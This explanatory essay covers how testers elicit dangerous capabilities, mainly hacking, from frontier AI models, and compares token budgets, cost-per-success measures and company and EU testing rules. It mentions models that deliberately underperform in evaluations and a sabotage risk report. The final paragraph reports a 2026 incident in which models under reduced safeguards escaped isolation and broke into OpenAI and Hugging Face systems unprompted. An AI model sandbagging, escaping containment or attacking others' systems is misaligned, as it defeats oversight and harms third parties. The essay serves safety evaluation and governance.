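A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The data scatter considerably around this trend, but the trend explains why a fixed budget can be ample for a ten-minute task and far too small for a ten-hour one.

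When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated 80% horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14. For one recent model, it rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. The trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

For a forecaster, the steeper trend probably matters more than the higher starting point. A trend 60% steeper on a logarithmic scale divides the doubling time by 1.6, so a doubling time of 4.7 months would become 2.9 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 17-fold instead of 6-fold. This is only an illustration, since AISI's 60% covers a shorter period than its 4.7-month estimate, but it shows how much a testing convention could distort plans for when stronger safeguards will be needed.

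The 14-hour figure is rough, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, so these tasks can't show where it would begin to fail.

AISI's method may also exaggerate the gap slightly. AISI calculated the horizons from "token-censored" success rates, which count an attempt as a failure if it hadn't succeeded within a given number of tokens. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) points out that a worker who expects to have a week for a job will approach it differently from one who expects to have a day. An agent with 50 million tokens might therefore do worse in its first 2.5 million than an agent told that was its limit. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is.

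The token cap seems to matter less for comparing models than for forecasting. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI matched each open-weight model with the closed models that performed most like it. The matches were the same with caps of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens.

### Cost per success

A higher cap raises the obvious question of where to stop. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes looking at the price of a success:

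cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

The expected cost of a success equals the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) had already proposed much the same measure for language models in general. In one of Irregular's challenges, which involved the misuse of a cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at $3.81 each. Despite the low success rate, the expected cost was only about $224 ($3.81 / 0.017), which many criminals could afford. On a harder challenge, with a success rate of 4.16% and a cost of $40.18 per attempt, it was $965.

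AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success at several token budgets. With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or hit a problem they can't solve. They recommend looking for the budget where this cost is lowest, to measure ability without overspending.

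AISI's illustrative model, with 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, shows how this works. Suppose its success rate rises by the same amount with each doubling, tokens cost $1 per million, and every attempt uses its full budget:

| Budget per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 5% | $40 |
| 3 million tokens | 8% | $37 |
| 10 million tokens | 17% | $57 |
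| 50 million tokens | 30% | $167 |

The cost is lowest at a budget of about 3 million tokens. An attacker who wants many cheap successes and doesn't care which targets fall would work near that budget. A tester who stopped there would report a success rate of 8% for a model that can reach at least 30%. To find out what the model can do, a tester should keep raising the budget until the success rate has nearly stopped rising, or report that it was still rising when the test ended.

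By this measure, many short attempts look more efficient than one long attempt. If the 8% were the model's chance on every task, 16 attempts of 3 million tokens would succeed at least once 74% of the time, using slightly fewer tokens than one long attempt with a 30% chance. But success rates usually differ between tasks, and on The Last Ones, ten attempts of 10 million tokens would have produced no completions.

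McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same token budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. It added only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and about 6 on TerminalBench. On those three benchmarks, splitting helped only near the top of the budget range, where each short attempt was still fairly long. Newer models also tended to gain less from splitting. Hacking involves the same kind of extended work on a computer, so testers probably shouldn't replace long attempts at hacking tasks with many short ones.

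### Feedback and early stopping

All the hacking results in the study come from tests in which the agent learned whether it had succeeded. This is realistic for a break-in, but someone who steals a thousand files may not know whether the valuable one is among them.

The effect of feedback varies by task. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the agent was told whether its answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no significant effect on success on the other three benchmarks. AISI has no such comparison for its hacking tasks.

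Scoring was generous even in the condition without feedback, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

On software tasks, however, METR (2026) found that quadrupling the token budget made little difference to Claude Opus 4.5's performance in Claude Code. METR raised the budget because the success curve had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, which is the sign AISI recommends watching for. The result is preliminary and covers one model from November 2025, but it is consistent with the small gains on SWE-Bench Pro. A curve that is still rising at the cap is a reason to run a longer test, though that test may show no further gains.

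Agents sometimes don't use their full budget. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post from METR staff, joelbkr gives the example of PostTrainBench, in which agents have ten hours to improve a language model. Several stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. McFadyen and colleagues found that on every non-hacking benchmark except TerminalBench, more than 90% of attempts without feedback ended because the agent kept repeating its answer. Raising the cap doesn't help such an agent, but ordinary elicitation work, such as changing the prompt or starting afresh, may.

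On METR's RE-Bench tasks, the score from a single attempt usually levelled off, but the best score among many attempts kept rising well after METR's staff had expected it to stop. They don't know why more tokens help on some tasks but not on others.

### Whether an expensive success matters

The sums involved in The Last Ones are probably too small for cost to limit the danger much. A full attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, according to AISI. If Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, as Fort estimated, a full attempt would cost about $425. At 3 successes in 10 attempts, each completed attack would cost roughly $1,400, or less if successful attempts end early. Twenty hours of an expert's time could easily cost more.

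Prices also fall, so an attack that only a rich organisation can afford this year may soon be affordable for a small gang. AISI estimated that the same 100 million tokens would cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Neither model could finish the range, so for now these cheaper models can carry out only part of an attack.

Cost per success is a poor measure of some threats. Irregular distinguishes criminals who try thousands of targets and can tolerate failures from a state that wants to get into one particular system. The state can afford almost any number of tokens, but a failed attempt may alert the defenders and close the way in. Its chance of succeeding within the first few tries matters more than the average cost, so testers need to report the success rate as well.

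When a test ends without any success, there is no cost per success to report, so Irregular recommends reporting how much the testers spent before giving up. A task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

Few reports give readers enough information to make these distinctions. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources, mostly announcements, leaderboards and system cards, for the benchmarks they used, and 42 gave no token budget. Some newer tests state their limits but set them low. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents 1,148 simulated network attacks and allows each agent one attempt of at most 300 turns and one hour. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 23.5% of them, with a median of 86 tool calls, so the turn limit probably didn't stop most of its attempts. Without a second run at a higher limit, nobody can say how many of the remaining 76.5% it would have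 completed with more time.

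## What developers' policies, government protocols and the EU code require

Most of the published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token budget. Anthropic and OpenAI can leave it out without breaking their frontier safety policies, which don't explicitly require one. In such a policy, a company names dangerous levels of ability, describes how it will test for them and sets out the precautions it plans to take. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish these policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

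The company policies are voluntary. Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary too, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

### Anthropic drops its numbers

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a test would give warning well before a larger model became dangerous. If the 1% refers to a training run that cost $500 million, it comes to $5 million.

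Anthropic didn't fully keep to this policy. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists the shortcomings it had found by October 2024. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and best-of-N (choosing the best of several answers). In one field, testers hadn't designed their evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. Another round of tests finished three days late because staff spent the extra time improving elicitation. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and began tracking the gaps.

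Anthropic also changed its rules that month. Testers now had to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and informally estimate how much scores would rise with further scaling and research. The maximum interval between tests rose from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. Anthropic argued that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Both points are fair, but it's much harder to tell whether a company has fallen short of "expected efforts" than whether it has missed a three-month deadline by three days.

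The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had a fairly detailed elicitation clause. It required Anthropic to test models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and to fine-tune them at least lightly to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Anthropic also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolds, further fine-tuning and expert prompts.

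Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer contains that clause. Anthropic now promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case that a model is risky, for example through capability evaluations. The policy doesn't specify whose skill the testers have to match, or whether they have to fine-tune the model or remove its refusals. Anthropic may well still do all of this, but it could stop without changing the policy.

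The weaker wording is part of a larger change. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has instead relied mainly on Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months with its evaluations, their results and its reasoning. A small difference in a score near a threshold now matters less, and whether readers find the argument convincing matters more.

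Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that meets the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. It must also do so if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests a review. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and publish their own assessment of the reasoning. Anthropic wants reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead, so they might catch a test that satisfied a fixed rule but elicited the model's capabilities poorly. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, which leaves them little time to run large tests of their own.

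### OpenAI's expected attacker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most specific elicitation clause of the three company policies. Tests should approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract" from the model. Testers therefore use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights, as it did with gpt-oss.

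OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had gone further, calling for tests on versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the weights. The newer rule makes sense for attackers who can reach the model only through OpenAI's servers. It doesn't cover a thief who copies the weights and fine-tunes them, so OpenAI's case that such a model is safe depends on the company's security as well as the model's test scores.

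OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolds and other methods keep improving. Yet a low score can end the inquiry. Every model covered by OpenAI's framework first goes through automated tests. If it stays below the warning levels, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model isn't dangerous and recommend no further action. Slower work, such as expert testing, happens only if the group asks for it. AISI's pilot scheme had the same weakness.

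OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it meets the EU code and Californian law, partly deals with this. The framework commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't say how large they are. OpenAI also reports there that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

OpenAI has a separate rule for models that underperform on purpose. Testers must either find an elicitation method that overcomes the behaviour or use a cautious upper estimate based on results obtained without such a method. The conflicting experiments on password-locked models showed that neither is easy.

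For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, though it may leave out sensitive details. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks it needs deeper testing and outside testing is "available and feasible".

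It is unclear how stable these arrangements are. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI was also reportedly rewriting the framework that month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Google's alert thresholds

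Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". They aim to measure both the model alone and the systems people will probably build with it. Google decides what is appropriate, and the clause does not mention fine-tuning or versions of the model that don't refuse requests.

Google is unusually open in acknowledging that others "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk, and it concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative. It therefore sets an alert threshold below each critical level of ability, so that it should have warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the threshold.

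For AI research, Google can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work, because it doesn't expect any other group to work much harder at AI research than it does. Its researchers elicit the models' capabilities every day, with far more effort than any test team could put in. This works well where the developer is also the most determined user. It wouldn't work for biological weapons, because Google doesn't develop them and so has no such work to look at.

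The April 2026 edition was the fourth in 23 months. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) lists six changes, including a new class of lower warning levels and stronger recommended security. None of them specifies how much effort to put into elicitation. Google's internal governance bodies decide whether a risk is acceptable, and Google may involve outside experts or governments where it considers this appropriate.

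### The EU code

The safety and security chapter of the EU code, published in July 2025, covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Signatories have to use state-of-the-art elicitation and minimize the risk of under-elicitation. The code lists computing time, scaffolds, tools, prompts and fine-tuning as ways to do this. At a minimum, testers have to match the elicitation skills of the attackers relevant to each risk. They also have to match the way people are likely to use the model, including the scaffolds and tools in planned products.

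The code also requires that test teams have enough computing time and engineering support to rerun evaluations and to fix bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. Companies must include a safety margin for under-elicitation when they set their risk levels.

Signatories send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are usually enough to reveal a common fault. If an agent refused in 30% of attempts, as AISI's model B4 did, the chance that at least one of five samples contains a refusal is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. For a bug that affects 2% of attempts, the chance of seeing it is only about 10%.

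Independent evaluators also have to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) | EU code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | "Significant" | Highest settings and best available scaffolds | "Appropriate" scaffolds and computing time | State of the art |
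| Whose skill to match | Not specified | The attacker in OpenAI's threat model | People likely to build systems with the model | Relevant attackers and likely users |
| Fine-tuning | Not specified | If OpenAI releases the weights | Not named in the clause | Named as a technique |
| Refusals | Not specified | Almost none in the tested version | Not named in the clause | Testers fix those that lower scores |
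| Who checks | Executives, and outside reviewers in some cases | Internal advisory group, leadership and a board committee | Internal governance bodies | AI Office and, usually, independent evaluators |

As written, the EU code is the strictest of the four, but what counts as "state of the art" changes over time. In early 2024 it might have meant a good ReAct scaffold and 500,000 tokens, but by 2026 a tester using the same set-up would have missed a great deal of a model's capability. The wording keeps the rule from going out of date, but companies and regulators have to agree on what current practice is.

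### The UK institute's protocol

In July 2025 the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* described the method its teams now follow. The institute had found it hard to build on earlier results because practices varied between teams and a prompt that helped with one model often didn't help with the next. The protocol covers how to run an elicitation experiment, which a rule about effort doesn't specify, but it doesn't bind companies.

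Researchers start with a baseline, such as the same model in a simple scaffold, because a score of 40% with a new scaffold means little without a baseline score to compare it to. They also choose the kind of analysis in advance.

They then run a small pilot study, which can expose broken tools and show how many attempts the full experiment needs. The number can be surprisingly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% at the usual level of statistical significance, a tester needs about 350 independent attempts with each scaffold:

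n ≈ 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353

The number 7.84 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detection. With a few dozen attempts, a researcher could easily miss a useful improvement and drop it.

The protocol also guards against data leakage, which happens when information about the test tasks influences the development of the agent. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 50 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 30%. The best of them will score about 42% on average, by luck alone. On a fresh set of tasks, that prompt would score about 30%. The new tasks also have to be fairly similar to the old ones. A prompt developed on website attacks may do badly on cryptography, and its low score there wouldn't show that the model is weak at cryptography.

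Researchers record both negative and positive results in a shared format. This saves colleagues from repeating failed ideas. It also shows how many prompts someone tried before finding the best one, which readers need to know to judge a score like the 42% in the example.

The AI Security Institute uses a checklist for elicitation. Researchers look for egregious failures and fix them, which is similar to METR's search for spurious failures. They also make sure the agent has suitable tools and work through prompting techniques that might help, such as step-by-step reasoning. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as evolving norms, which a working group keeps up to date.

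The institute also varies the elicitation to represent different attackers, who may differ in their skill at building agents, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. A skilled biologist with a chatbot and a programmer with a large budget but no knowledge of biology would need separate tests, because a single score could underestimate what both can do.

### Where the industry agrees

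The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers often test a model's hacking ability at three stages. They measure its maximum ability before adding safeguards, test it again with the safeguards in place, and test it once more close to release to catch any gains from late training. A test close to release would have helped with o1-preview, whose final version solved far more high-school hacking challenges than a near-final one.

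The Frontier Model Forum also recommends combining several kinds of evidence, because one evaluation is unlikely to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. It hasn't determined which combination is enough. The Forum acknowledges that developers' results are difficult to compare because there is no standard way to build scaffolds, write prompts or choose tools. If one company reports 60% on a set of challenges and another reports 45%, the second company's model may still be more capable if its team was less skilled at testing it.

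CAISI's published advice deals mainly with cheating. Its emphasis on clear instructions and transcript review helps with under-elicitation too.

### What companies reported in 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that elicitation has become a standard topic in these documents. It has a general section on elicitation of about a page, and short sections on elicitation for hacking and harmful manipulation. The chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear risks has a section on whether the model notices that it is being tested and underperforms on purpose. The chapters on all three risks also cover independent outside testing. But the report spends so little of its more than 90 pages on elicitation that there is room for the main settings but not much room for details such as how scores changed as the testers put in more work.

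Anthropic had a different problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It reported in the model's system card that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that the model had crossed one of the thresholds for automating AI research. Doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like, Anthropic explained in February 2026. It decided that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but it also published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. This was sensible, since more elicitation wouldn't have helped much if the tests had become too easy to distinguish a model that had crossed the threshold from one that hadn't.

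When Anthropic announced what Claude Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD, it gave much more detail about its set-up, including the scaffold, the number of runs and the cost. Companies evidently can publish such details, but they have less reason to do so when a model scores low, which is when readers most need them.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a company acting before it had proof. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, after more evaluations, it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that can find and exploit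 unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's conclusion therefore applied to Astra together with a scaffold, as its framework requires. If OpenAI had waited for proof before acting, it would have lost more than three weeks. The early warning worked because the first tests already showed a large advance. A model whose ability appeared only after a month of fine-tuning might not have triggered the warning.

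### Which attacker to match

Under all the rules, testers should try hard, but people disagree about how hard. Some think testers should match a realistic attacker. Others think they should match the best-resourced attacker in the world, or add a margin for methods that nobody has invented yet.

AISI's illustrative model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, so the token budget a company chooses for testing can determine whether it has to add safeguards. Suppose safeguards are required at a 25% success rate. If the company expects criminals to use 10 million tokens per attempt and tests with that budget, it measures about 17% and adds none. If it tests with 50 million to match what a government would use, it measures 30% and has to add them. It also has to add them if it tests with 10 million but includes a margin for two more doublings of the budget, which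 raises the estimate to about 28%.

Matching a realistic attacker is the most practical standard, and OpenAI and the EU code both use a form of it. It also keeps a company from restricting a useful model because of an attack that only a few organisations could carry out. But applying it requires deciding which attackers are realistic. The Frontier Model Forum found that most company policies focus on people with little skill and generally don't set thresholds for elite, well-resourced hacking groups. It suggests that these groups may gain less from AI and care more about international norms, but acknowledges that they could do the most harm.

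No company can fully match the best-resourced attacker. A government could have hundreds of specialists work on a stolen model for a year, while a company's test team has weeks. But a government with those specialists may not need the model for most attacks, so the model could add less danger than you would expect from the government's budget.

In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic assumes different attackers for different dangers. For known chemical and biological weapons, it considers people with a basic technical education. For new ones, it considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Once AI can automate large research teams, it includes the most capable states. These descriptions are meant for developers' safety arguments, but they would also be a good guide to elicitation. A company could use its least demanding tests for the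 first group and save its largest efforts for abilities that a government would want.

A margin is still necessary because even a realistic attacker can use next year's scaffold, but it is hard to decide how large the margin should be. Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer because it couldn't justify the number, OpenAI doesn't publish its margins, and Google may adjust its alert thresholds if its buffer no longer seems adequate given the pace of progress. The AI Security Institute hopes elicitation experiments can help, since a score that takes great effort to reach today may show what later models will do easily. Palisade's InterCode-CTF result with GPT-4o is encouraging because newer models matched it with an ordinary set-up. A company could run such experiments regularly and use the results to set its margin.

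The best standard for most decisions is probably to match the strongest attacker who would plausibly want to use the model for that particular harm, and add a margin large enough to last until the next test. The margin has to be much larger for a model with public weights, because the company can't withdraw them.

### Cost, vagueness and secrecy

Thorough elicitation is expensive because it takes computing time and skilled staff, and it may delay a release. A small developer may not be able to afford anything like OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss. A company that can't afford the tests needed to rule out an ability can instead assume that the model has it and add safeguards, but these also cost money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, so a careful test that shows the safeguards aren't needed might save more than it costs.

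Words like "appropriate" and "significant" give a company a lot of freedom. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 framework clearly better than the old one but "underspecified". Its criticism is mainly about safeguards, not elicitation. Anthropic responds to this kind of objection by saying that detailed methods go out of date, and its own history supports this. If a rule had fixed the number of tokens in 2023, testers would have had good reason to exceed that number by 2026.

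A company could avoid both problems by keeping the method flexible and making the report specific. The report would state the scaffold, the number of attempts, the token budget, whether the tested version refused requests, what fine-tuning the testers did, and whether scores were still rising when testing ended. Outsiders could then judge whether the effort was appropriate. A company could still test badly, but a bad test would be much easier to recognise.

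Publishing the set-up might also help attackers. A scaffold that doubles a model's success rate in a safety test could do the same for a criminal, and fine-tuning data for biological weapons would be far more dangerous. Developers therefore have good reason to keep some code and data private, but little reason to leave out the token budget or the number of attempts, since an attacker could learn nearly as much from a few experiments. Reviewers who see the full version can check the withheld material, and under Anthropic's policy they also assess whether the company has held back too much.

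Elicitation can itself be dangerous because the tested model has fewer safeguards and more tools than the public one. During internal hacking tests at OpenAI in 2026, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Isolating the tests more securely is better than testing only the restricted version, which would avoid this danger but bring back the false failures that refusals cause. It is also better to tighten the isolation before each increase in tools or budget, because a test that brings out more of a model's hacking ability also gives it a better chance of escaping.
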